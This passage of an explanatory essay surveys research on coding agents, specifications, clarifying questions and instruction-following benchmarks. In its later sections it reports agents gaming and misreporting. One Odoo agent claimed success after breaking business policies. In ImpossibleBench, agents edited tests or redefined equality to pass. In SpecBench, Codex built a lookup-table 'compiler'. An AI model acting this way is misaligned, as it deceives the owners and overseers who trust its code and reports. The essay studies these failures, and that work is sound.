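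For 6 to 8 percent of all requirements, an agent understood the requirement but still got the code wrong. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if a customer's history was malformed, but return an empty result if the history was valid and empty. However, its code began by converting its input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed history into a valid empty one, so the program never reported the error. Asking the client more questions would not have prevented this bug, because the model already understood the requirement.

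Small failure rates add up over a whole task. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5 percent of requirements. With five requirements per task, about 54 percent of tasks would be fully correct if failures were independent (0.885⁵ ≈ 0.54). The model got 67 percent of tasks fully correct, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in the harder tasks.

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that getting the information was only part of the problem. The agents they tested had to build 480 projects from short, vague requests and could ask up to 16 questions about each. Depending on the model, the agents recovered 44 to 74 percent of the hidden constraints, but even the best passed only 38.2 percent of the test cases.

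Asking more questions didn't reliably help. On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues let the model GLM-5.1 ask 24 questions instead of 16. It recovered more constraints, but the share of test cases it passed fell from 37.4 to 34.4 percent. Giving it example inputs and outputs as files it could run raised the figure to 61.8 percent, although it could have got the same examples by asking. An agent can check its code against a runnable example immediately, but it has to remember and interpret an answer from a conversation.

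Peng and colleagues also tried giving agents every available answer at the start, attached to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with a complete, well-organised document. An author should therefore put the answers into the specification rather than leave them in the chat. This is essential in spec-as-source, because the next model to generate the code may not have access to the chat.

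It may also be better to finish asking questions before coding starts. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between asking questions and coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. The researchers suspect that the agents confused their old assumptions with the client's later answers. Luna and Flash were among the lowest-scoring of the nine models, though, and stronger models may handle the alternation better.

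### Finding a question worth asking

An agent can easily produce a long list of questions, but most owners will lose patience with it. A good question is one whose answer changes what the program does. One way to find such questions is to have a model write several programs from the same text and see where they disagree. For the refund rule, it works like this:

1. Reduce the rule to a small function that takes the time of the cancellation and the start of the booking, and returns whether the customer gets a refund.
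2. Ask a model to write that function several times, starting afresh from the specification each time.
3. Make a list of test inputs, including some close to the limits in the rule.
4. Run every program on every input and group the programs that give the same results.
5. If there is more than one group, pick an input on which the groups differ and ask the owner what should happen.

Suppose some of the programs use the 24-hour reading and the others the calendar-day reading. For a booking that starts at 09:00 on Friday, they give these results:

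| Customer cancels | 24-hour reading | Calendar-day reading |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Refund | Refund |
| Thursday 08:00 | Refund | Refund |
| Thursday 23:00 | No refund | Refund |
| Friday 07:00 | No refund | No refund |

The readings give different results only for the cancellation at 23:00 on Thursday, which comes ten hours before the booking but on the previous date. The agent can ask the owner, "If someone cancels at 23:00 for a 09:00 booking the next day, do they get their money back?" The owner can answer this without reading any code or knowing that the sentence was ambiguous.

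The answer "yes" doesn't settle the whole rule, because it fits both the calendar-day reading and a rule that allows refunds up to eight hours before the booking. The owner still has to turn the answer into a general sentence, which another round of programs can test.

The method also depends on which inputs are tested. For a 09:00 booking, the two readings differ only for cancellations between 09:00 and midnight on the day before. If no test input falls within those 15 hours, the programs will appear to agree.

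### ClarifyGPT

The method comes from *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The system has a model write a few difficult inputs, then creates many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number. If all the programs give the same outputs for these inputs, the system treats the requirement as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by output, shows the model one from each group, and has it work out what to ask. For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", it asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. An earlier tool, GPT-Engineer, asked five questions about the same problem, including which programming language to use, although the problem already contained a line of Python.

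Mu and colleagues tested the system on 427 short Python problems and found 140 of them ambiguous. Ten people answered its questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71 to 81 percent. The participants could always find the right answer from test cases that showed the expected results, whereas owners often have to decide what they want before they can answer.

ClarifyGPT needs results that a computer can compare, so it suits a refund calculation much better than the layout of a page. A more basic weakness is that it can't detect a gap that the model always fills in the same way. Suppose the model chooses the 24-hour reading with probability *q* each time, independently, and otherwise chooses the calendar-day reading. With *k* programs and suitable inputs, the chance of seeing a disagreement is

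1 − *q*ᵏ − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With five programs, that probability is 94 percent if the model is equally likely to choose either reading, 41 percent if *q* is 0.9, and 5 percent if *q* is 0.99. The experiments on coding style showed that models' defaults are often very consistent. If the owner wants the calendar-day rule and the model nearly always assumes 24 hours, the programs will usually agree on the wrong behaviour and nothing will alert the owner.

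### Missed and needless questions

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask about gaps without help from such a method. It uses 419 programming contest problems, each with one to three details deleted. At every turn, the model can ask one question or write the program.

The models mostly wrote the program instead of asking about gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, although problems had an average of 1.65 gaps. When there was one gap, the best model asked about it 30 percent of the time. When there were two, no model found both more than 8 percent of the time, and when there were three, almost no model ever found them all. Models were best at noticing missing units or numerical precision, and much worse at noticing missing rules for comparing items, such as how to break a tie. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier,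 so current ones may do better.

Some of the errors that Fang and colleagues attribute to missing details look more like failures to follow the text. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack would never be empty, and the model wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed. But the remaining text specified 100 cards, so the model had the information it needed.

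ClarEval reports much better results. Over a whole conversation, GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing technical conditions, taking only about 1.5 turns on average for each. Much of the difference is probably because ClarEval assessed the questions agents asked, whereas ClarifyCodeBench let models start coding without asking any. If so, models are better at asking questions than at deciding to ask them, and a developer can make that decision by telling the agent to ask before it codes.

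Asking about everything also wastes the owner's time with needless questions. ClarifyGPT can ask such questions because the programs it compares may disagree when one has a bug, even if the requirement is clear. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), the Peking University group behind ClarifyCodeBench, tried to reduce both problems with *CONTRA*, a method that starts with the question instead of the programs.

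CONTRA prompts a model to list possible questions and write two plausible answers to each. It drops any question that is irrelevant or that the specification already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, and CONTRA runs all six on the same inputs. It counts a group's result only if at least two of the three programs agree, which makes a single bug less likely to affect the outcome. It keeps the question if the two groups' results differ on some input.

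For the refund rule, three programs would use the 24-hour reading and three the calendar-day reading, and the two groups would give different results for the cancellation at 23:00. This works even if the model would always use the 24-hour reading unless told otherwise. A question about whether to store times as text or as numbers would fail the test, because both groups would refund the same customers. CONTRA still depends on the model generating the question.

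After each answer, CONTRA checks which questions still need asking. If the owner of the booking site chooses the 24-hour reading, the agent no longer has to ask about time zones, provided the site stores each booking as an exact moment. That answer reduces the 48 readings of the refund rule to 8.

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with other methods on the ClarifyCodeBench problems and on 80 problems with nothing missing. Each method could ask up to five questions per problem. The table gives averages over four models.

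| Method | Gaps found | Questions that found a new gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides whether to ask | 19% | 42% |
| A second agent reviews that decision | 24% | 33% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

CONTRA found twice as many gaps as the models did by themselves, but still missed most of them. The last column may be a little unfair to every method, since a question counted as needless unless it matched one on the annotators' list. In a separate comparison using a smaller model, Claude Code found only 6 percent of the gaps and CONTRA found 21 percent. Each asked questions on 5 percent of the problems that had no gaps.

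Finding more gaps barely improved the programs. GPT-5.5 found 15 percent of the gaps on its own and 37 percent with CONTRA, but the share of incomplete problems it solved rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. Models can often fill in the missing detail in a contest problem, and the original problem may have been in their training data. An Upwork client's private requirements can't have been, which may be why questions helped so much more in SWE-Clar. The owner's refund policy is more like those requirements than like a contest problem.

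An owner can also catch some unasked questions by reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that lists these decisions. On 40 small changes to Python projects, it listed 262. The agent had not reported 116 of them, and the plugin found those by reviewing the code independently.

### Requirements that appear only in use

Questions work best when the owner already knows the answer. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users are less helpful. Six models had to turn requests of about a dozen words into full requirement documents for 341 games, small apps and websites. A model played the users, who either answered precisely, answered vaguely or kept changing their minds. These three styles were taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents.

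On a scale from −1 to 1, the documents scored an average of 0.61 with precise users, 0.43 with vague ones and 0.44 with those who changed their minds. With this last group, questions often became more productive after several rounds because new requirements emerged only then, so an agent that stopped asking early would have missed them.

Even these users were easier to question than many real ones, because the model playing them had the complete requirements from the start. The simulated client in SWE-Clar had a similar advantage. When a real client had changed a requirement during the job, Li and colleagues gave the simulated client the final version at the beginning.

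In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69 percent of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation, and the other 31 percent came up later. Some clients may have already known about the late requirements and not mentioned them. Others probably thought of them when they saw the software, as Brooks would have expected, but the records don't distinguish the two cases.

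Suppose the owner of the booking site answers every question about the refund rule and chooses the calendar-day reading. A few months later, some customers start booking three evenings and cancelling two the night before, which costs them nothing and leaves rooms empty. The owner now wants to limit free cancellations, a requirement that none of the questions about "a day" would have led to. A model with information about how other booking sites work might have raised the problem in advance, but the owner could only have guessed how many customers would do this and what limit the rest would accept.

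## Measuring whether the model follows the text

Even if the owner of the booking site writes down every decision clearly, the agent can still build something else. Models followed such decisions well in small programs, but a real specification contains many more rules, including some about how the agent should work. Researchers who check such rules one by one find that agents break many of them.

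### Why a rule in the text is only an influence

A model receives the specification as text, along with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), tool descriptions, the user's request and any code the agent has opened. It generates its next step from all of this and from tendencies it learned in training. A sentence in the specification changes how likely each step is, but it can't block a step that violates it, and the violation doesn't cause an error message. As McMillan (2026) points out in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, an instruction file has no built-in confirmation that the agent followed it, so its author may never notice a missed rule.

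Coding agents sometimes carry out a task even when a project's rules forbid it. Many open-source projects have written rules about AI contributions, and some ban them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected 455 such rules from 102 communities and tested whether agents followed them. The agents opened the files containing the rules in only 3.5 percent of runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the four models ever obeyed a rule requiring it to decline to contribute, which would have meant refusing the user's request, even when the exact rule was in the prompt.

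Habits from training are harder to detect, because they often agree with the rule. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from doing the same thing by default. It tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scored 256 rules individually. It also ran tasks with a rule left out to see what models did by default, and used existing labels for rules without this evidence. The models followed 72 to 86 percent of the rules that applied. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the defaults, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

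That figure understates the effect because the overall score includes those rules, which made up about 52 percent of the verdicts. They scored about 12 points lower than the other rules (5.8 ÷ 0.48).

An AI judge contributed to 87 percent of the verdicts. When the researchers substituted a different judge on a small sample, the two agreed only 62 percent of the time, so the exact scores are uncertain. But the gap was larger among verdicts from scripts alone, so the judge probably didn't cause it.

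An owner whose refund policy resembles everyone else's may get the right website mostly because the model would have built it anyway. A policy that differs from the usual one is a better test. If most booking sites in the model's training data keep the booking fee when they give a refund, a site that returns it is stronger evidence that the model followed the words "fees included".

The specification can also conflict with other instructions. In a separate experiment with nine older models, Huang and colleagues placed contradictory rules in different parts of the agent's input. On average, the models followed system prompts, project files such as CLAUDE.md and the user's requests equally well. They usually followed any of these over the descriptions of tools and of skills (reusable instructions for one kind of job). The experiment covered only four invented conflicts, and three of the nine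 models showed a different order, so an author can't rely on a rule taking priority because of where it is placed.

### Most of the rules, but seldom all of them

A developer can reject a working bug fix because the agent changed files it should have left alone. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow all the constraints attached to a task. They took 358 tasks from 23 real repositories and had a model add 2,836 constraints of the kinds developers give agents. A request might require the agent to edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it and add a test. Scripts and an AI judge then checked the code and the record of the agent's actions.

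The researchers tested ten models, nine of them in two agent programs, OpenCode and Cline. Claude Opus 4.8, tested only in Cline, did best. It met 70.1 percent of individual constraints but satisfied every item on the checklist in only 19.0 percent of tasks. It completed 43.6 percent of tasks, so in at least 24.6 percent of all tasks it solved the problem but failed at least one checklist item.

The tasks have 2,836 ÷ 358 ≈ 7.9 constraints on average. If the agent had a 70.1 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, the calculation used earlier for open decisions would give

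0.701^7.9 ≈ 0.06.

The agent passed about three times as many tasks as that, even though the checklist included 600 more items about how constraints relate to one another, such as whether the agent did things in the required order.

One explanation is that failures cluster, with many in the difficult tasks and few in the easy ones. But independent failures could also produce much of the excess, because some tasks have more constraints than others. If half the tasks had 4 constraints and half had 12, the average would be 8, but the agent would pass 24 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, or 13 percent overall. Constraints also differ in difficulty, so the 19 percent suggests clustering without proving it. If failures do cluster, a team can concentrate its reviews on difficult tasks instead of reviewing everything about equally.

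The strict score is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Five senior engineers judged 94 percent of the constraints in 50 tasks feasible. If the other 6 percent are spread randomly across tasks, nearly four tasks in ten contain at least one constraint that an agent can't meet, or can meet only by leaving the task unfinished. Some tasks also deliberately include conflicting constraints, with one marked as more important, and an agent that correctly breaks the less important one still fails under the strict score. These problems affect the 70.1 percent figure much less. At that rate, the best agent broke two or three constraints per task on average.

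Compliance also depends on the agent program that runs the model. With the same specification, GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5 percent of checklist items in OpenCode and 30.8 percent in Cline. Agent programs differ in their prompts, tools and workflow, and ANCHOR doesn't show which difference mattered. A specification may therefore work less well after a team switches to another agent program.

### Longer sessions

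*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) tests what happens when instructions accumulate. Each of its 100 projects has a repository file of standing rules and a conversation of 5 to 10 turns, in which the user asks for features and adds or changes rules. On average, a project has 91 constraints to check over about seven turns. The researchers ran 11 models in Claude Code. The table shows GLM-5.2, which did best, and two Anthropic models.

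| Model | Single constraints met, turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | Turns with every constraint met, 1–2 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 76% | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 76% | 19% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 50% | 5% | 0% |

Earlier constraints seem to stay in force, so later turns have more of them, and this alone makes it rarer for a turn to satisfy every one. It can't explain why the share of individual constraints satisfied also fell. However, the last turns come only from the longest projects, which may have been harder in other ways.

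The software still mostly worked. By the end of the conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 had implemented 90 percent of the features the users wanted. An owner who judged the agent by trying out the website would have noticed few of the broken rules.

As the conversation went on, agents kept following rules from the repository file better than rules from the chat. They had particular trouble when the user replaced an earlier rule, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation. This is another reason to move requirements from the chat into a file. When the owner edits the refund rule there and starts a new session, the agent reads only the current version. But Wen and colleagues didn't test edited files, and the rules in the file were different from those in the chat.

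McMillan studied sessions with only one request. He gave Claude Code a trivial rule, to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and varied the rest of the instruction file across 1,650 sessions. Without the rule, the models never wrote the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60 percent of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65 percent at 100 lines, 68 percent at 250 and 64 percent at 500. These differences could be due to chance, and a statistical test favoured the hypothesis that length has no effect. Within this range, length did no detectable harm to compliance, although many developers advise keeping these files short.

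The position of the rule in the file made no detectable difference either. A second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions also had no detectable effect, which is surprising if everything the model reads influences its output.

Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. The odds that it added the comment dropped by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function in a session. For example, an agent with an 80 percent chance of adding the comment has odds of 4 to 1. Ten functions later, its odds are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 to 1, or a chance of about 69 percent.

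McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the results and hadn't set out to test it. Of the three tasks with many functions, one showed a steep decline, one a moderate decline and one no overall decline. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, which looks more like unreliable compliance from the start than slow forgetting. Still, a team worried about compliance might do better to give the agent smaller jobs than to shorten the file.

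### Which rules agents follow

McMillan's rule was very simple, yet Sonnet 4.6 still failed to follow it in about a third of functions. Newer models seem to do better. Tsuchida and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a similar rule in 86 tasks from real Python repositories. They added it as the last line of each project's own context file and tried four wordings. A session counted as a success only if the agent marked every function it had added or changed.

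| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment …" | 78% | 72% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add …" | 64% | 36% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without …" | 71% | 17% |

In McMillan's study, Sonnet 4.6 marked every function in only about a third of its sessions. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because some of McMillan's tasks required more than fifteen functions, while a bug fix usually needs far fewer.

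The effect of wording is a bigger problem for using prose as source code. All four sentences require the same comment in the same places. A compiler would produce equivalent programs from four equivalent statements, but Sonnet 5 followed one sentence four times as often as another. An author can't find the best wording by making the rule clearer, since all four are clear. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so the differences may come from those particular sentences rather than their types. Two other models, run in a different agent program, followed no wording in more than 21 percent of sessions, and one of them followed the version with a reason most often.

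Simple rules about the finished files are the easiest. In MTAC-IFBench, agents almost always used the required file encoding and put files in the right place. A rule like this concerns one file, the agent can apply it when it writes that file, and the required encoding is often the one it would have used anyway. The results for some of ANCHOR's categories, averaged over seven models in both agent programs, show what is harder:

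| Subject of the constraint | Average share met |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 72% |
| Security and dangerous operations | 69% |
| Which files to change, and how much | 67% |
| Testing | 57% |
| Choosing and using tools | 56% |
| Workflow | 50% |
| Reporting what the agent did | 41% |

An agent can often satisfy the constraints near the top of the table by not doing something, while those near the bottom require it to do something extra at the right time. Each of the first two rows is based on only 49 constraints, so their exact order means little.

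Rules about order are especially hard to follow. When ANCHOR required one step and then another, agents did both in the right order only 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent when they had to meet two constraints in any order. A rule such as "Reproduce the bug before you fix it" applies only once, near the start. If the agent misses that step, the finished code looks the same and contains no reminder of the rule. An agent can rename a badly named function later, but it can't go back and reproduce the bug before fixing it. The AI judge was also least reliable on these items. Its known errors included accepting steps done in the wrong order, so the true figure may be lower.

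Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the version with "if" did worse than the plain instruction because the agent has to notice that the condition applies. Harness-IF seems to contradict them, since models followed 80 percent of its conditional rules and 76 percent of its plain commands. But its conditional rules and plain commands also asked for different things, whereas Tsuchida's team changed only the wording.

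The evidence on numerical rules is mixed too. They were among the least followed in MTAC-IFBench, but models followed 79 percent of them in Harness-IF. The rules in Harness-IF set upper and lower limits, while those in MTAC-IFBench also included exact values. An agent can stay under 500 words by being brief, but to write exactly 12 lines it has to count them, and count again after every edit.

### Instructions in real projects

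Most of these tests used rules that researchers had written or selected. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead tested instructions from developers' own context files against the commits that agents made while each file was in force. A model wrote a small script to check each instruction, and the scripts produced results for 2,053 of the instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits.

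Few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4 percent of them every time and 37.3 percent never. Part of this split is inevitable, because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86 percent either every time or never.

The scripts are a more serious problem. One of the researchers read 94 of them and found that 29 percent did not test the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example from the file as a literal requirement, so a script could report that an agent never followed an instruction when it always did. Other scripts were too lenient and passed commits that contained nothing for them to check. The real share of ignored instructions could therefore be well above or below 37 percent.

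If the split is real, a team could look at a few commits, find the instructions that its agent ignores, and reword them or turn them into automatic checks. This works only for instructions that leave a trace. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction to use a tool that looks for mistakes and poor style, but nobody can tell from the finished files whether the agent ran it. Voria and colleagues could test only 14 percent of the instructions they had extracted.

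### Specification satisficing

Agents seem to break many rules because they never notice them. Zhu and colleagues had a model classify the failures in ANCHOR, and it attributed 38 percent to constraints the agent had apparently not noticed, 22 percent to constraints the agent had given too low a priority, and only 5 percent to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on the record of each run, but Wang and Zhang (2026) studied a similar kind of failure more closely in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*.

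The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough. By Wang and Zhang's definition, an agent does this to a specification when three conditions hold:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement.
2. It then commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that choice for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

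Their main example concerns cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into typed objects. The task was to make cattrs keep the fields it could convert when others failed. A method called refine would then accept new data, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". (Structured fields are the ones that had already converted.)

The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as the sentence requires. But then a failed field missing from the new data would lose its original error message. The agent kept the message, although nobody had asked for that, by merging all the old input with all the new data. This meant that new data could overwrite a good field. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and then reinterpreted "preserving" to fit its design.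 The code failed two of 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

Nothing was wrong with the sentence, and the agent had understood it. Wang and Zhang sort the reasons agents give into four types. The table adds an example of each from the booking site and the number of cases GPT-5.6 Luna reported across 113 tasks.

| Type of reason | What the agent might conclude about refunds | Cases |
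|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | Credit towards another booking also counts as getting money "back". | 36 |
| Narrowed scope | Nobody will cancel the same booking twice, so the code needn't handle it. | 22 |
| Lowered standard | Returning the price without the fee is close enough. | 19 |
| Perceived conflict | Refunds conflict with "Sale bookings are final", so the refund rule can give way. | 13 |

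The last type shows how a flaw in the specification can lead to a compliance failure.

Developers often ask an agent to review its own work, but this rarely catches satisficing. The agent applies the same reasoning when it reviews the code as when it wrote it, so it still finds its choice reasonable and doesn't count it as a mistake.

Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, sends the agent a message just before it writes code. The message claims to come from the maintainers of the task description, who may revise it, and asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it plans to do, and why. Because the message doesn't ask about mistakes, the agent can report its choice as helpful advice. A second message explains that the first did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. The agent then has to list alternatives, check each reported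 choice against the description, and decide again. In the cattrs task, the agent returned to its first design, found a way to keep the error message as well, and passed all 69 tests.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, SatisFix raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, averaged over four runs. Three existing self-correction methods reached at most 46.2 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 53.3 to 57.1 percent and Qwen3.8-27B from 42.3 to 47.8 percent. For Luna, the cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90.

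The improvement seems to come from the advisory role. When Wang and Zhang asked the same question without that role, Luna solved 43.4 percent of the tasks in a single run, the same as with no help. When they kept the role but dropped the second look, it solved 47.8 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for the full method. That last difference is only two tasks and could easily be luck.

Measured this way, satisficing explains only a modest part of the failures. Luna failed 55.7 percent of the tasks without help, and SatisFix prevented about one in nine of those failures. The method queries the agent only once, so it misses choices that the agent makes later. A reported choice may also be harmless, because the agent sometimes said only that it was unsure.

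The owner of the booking site can use the same idea without pretence, because the owner can revise the specification. Before the agent starts coding, the owner could ask, "Which of these rules do you plan to handle differently from how I wrote them, and should I change the text?" Nobody has tested this version, but it requires only one message.

### A policy the agent ignored

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes agents breaking explicit business rules. The researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock and staff, and gave an agent tasks with written policies. The agent had to carry out each task by writing and running code. They tested it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are both old now.

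One policy allowed the agent to order goods only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, so a correct filter needs one line. The agent instead wrote code that treated a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. That code would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Tools and reject a Texan one called Lone Star Supplies.

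In another task, an employee wanted time off and the policy required the days to be consecutive. The agent scheduled separate days and reported that it had completed the task. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues think this is because Odoo returned an error whenever the code used a wrong field name, but accepted orders and schedules that broke the company's policies. The agent fixed the errors it saw and took code that ran without errors as a sign that it had finished the task.

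## Checking the code against the specification

Unlike Odoo, an acceptance test can report an error when the software breaks a business rule, such as the owner's refund policy. The test is usually a small program that sets up a situation, runs the software and compares the result with what the specification requires. For a large program, it may be the only check anyone makes, because agents write code faster than people can read it.

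### Turning a sentence into tests

The owner's longer refund rule was: "A customer who cancels at least 24 hours before the booking starts, by the venue's clock, gets the full price back, fees included, on the card that paid. Cancelling the same booking again pays nothing." To test it, someone has to choose a booking and work out the right result by hand. Suppose a customer paid $100 plus a $5 fee by card for a room booked from 10:00 on Saturday.

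| Customer cancels | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Friday 09:59 | $105 to the card |
| Friday 10:00 | $105 to the card |
| Friday 10:01 | Nothing |
| Friday 09:00, and again at 09:05 | $105 to the card, once |

Three of the four tests use times close to the 24-hour limit because programmers often write "more than" when a rule says "at least". The $105 amount catches a program that keeps the fee.

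Writing the tests also reveals gaps in the rule. It doesn't specify what late cancellers get, so whoever wrote "Nothing" in the third row had to assume it. Another gap appears on the weekend when the clocks go back. Someone who cancels at 10:30 on Saturday for 10:00 on Sunday is 23.5 hours early by the clock, but 24.5 hours actually pass. The owner added "by the venue's clock" to settle the time zone and probably never thought about the clock change.

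Four tests cover very little of what the program can do. A year has 525,600 minutes in which a booking could start, and a customer could cancel in any of the 43,200 minutes in the 30 days before it. That makes about 22.7 billion combinations, even with the same price and card. People trust a few tests because programs usually treat similar cases alike, but programs don't always do so. For example, a program that uses the server's clock would pass all four tests if the server and the venue were in the same time zone. A mathematical proof can cover every case, but it needs a formal specification.

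### When one agent writes everything

Suppose the owner types only the original, shorter refund rule and uses "a day" to mean the previous calendar date. An agent expands the rule into a specification that says 24 hours, then writes the tests and the code from that specification. A customer who cancels a 09:00 Friday booking at 23:00 on Thursday should get a refund under the rule the owner intended. The code pays none, yet every test passes because the tests are based on the same misreading. Many people read only part of an agent's drafts, so the first person to notice may be a customer.

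Adding more agents as reviewers may not catch misunderstandings of what the owner wanted. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that reviewers who work from the same documents can find ordinary defects but gain no new evidence about what people wanted. They do not test this with an experiment, but it is hard to see how a reviewer who has only the agent's specification could discover that the owner meant something else.

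A separate test writer who starts from the owner's own sentence has a better chance of catching a misreading. A second model may well misread the sentence the same way the first did. A person who knows the business is more likely to notice the mistake.

Hidden tests, which the agent can't see while it works, stop it from fitting its code to the particular test cases. But if their author misread the rule too, code that issues the wrong refunds will pass them, just as it would pass visible tests.

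Asking the owner to approve the acceptance criteria can catch the misreading if the criteria include the right example. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. An owner might skim past "at least 24 hours" but object to "cancels at 23:00 on Thursday for 09:00 on Friday, no refund". A short table of such cases is therefore more useful to the owner than the test code.

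### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

An agent that can see the tests may write code to pass them instead of following the specification. To measure this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the specification. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test expected 3. A program could then pass only by violating the specification. The instructions told agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

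GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on tasks from real repositories with one altered value, but only 2.9 percent of the time on short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others added a special case for the tested input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. When two tests required different outputs for the same input, some agents counted the calls to a function and changed its output on the second call.

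Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since tests also help agents that aren't cheating. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write special cases to pass them. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced cheating much more for OpenAI's models than for Claude Opus 4.1. On repository tasks with contradictory tests, it cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent.

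Those models are now old, but *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer ones on impossible versions of the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent.

Few real tests contradict the specification outright; more of them are correct but cover too little. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables and group results, while a hidden test did both in one query. The specification already required every combination, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests.

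Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. This gap was smaller for more capable models and tended to be larger for larger programs, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the worst results.

In the most extreme case, a C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected versions by their visible scores, so it kept the table. A team that generates several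 versions and picks the one that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as "reward hacking". That term seems too strong for an unfinished database, as they partly acknowledge, although the effect on the database's users is much the same.

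Showing the agent more tests, including some that combine features, narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler and made almost no difference for several other programs. More tests seem to help when the agent could have built the feature but had no sign that it was missing.

Even a large test suite can miss a whole category of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developer had used a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed them all. It passed only 83.3 percent of SpecBench's hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The developer's suite contained only valid programs, so it never tested whether the compiler would reject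 invalid ones.

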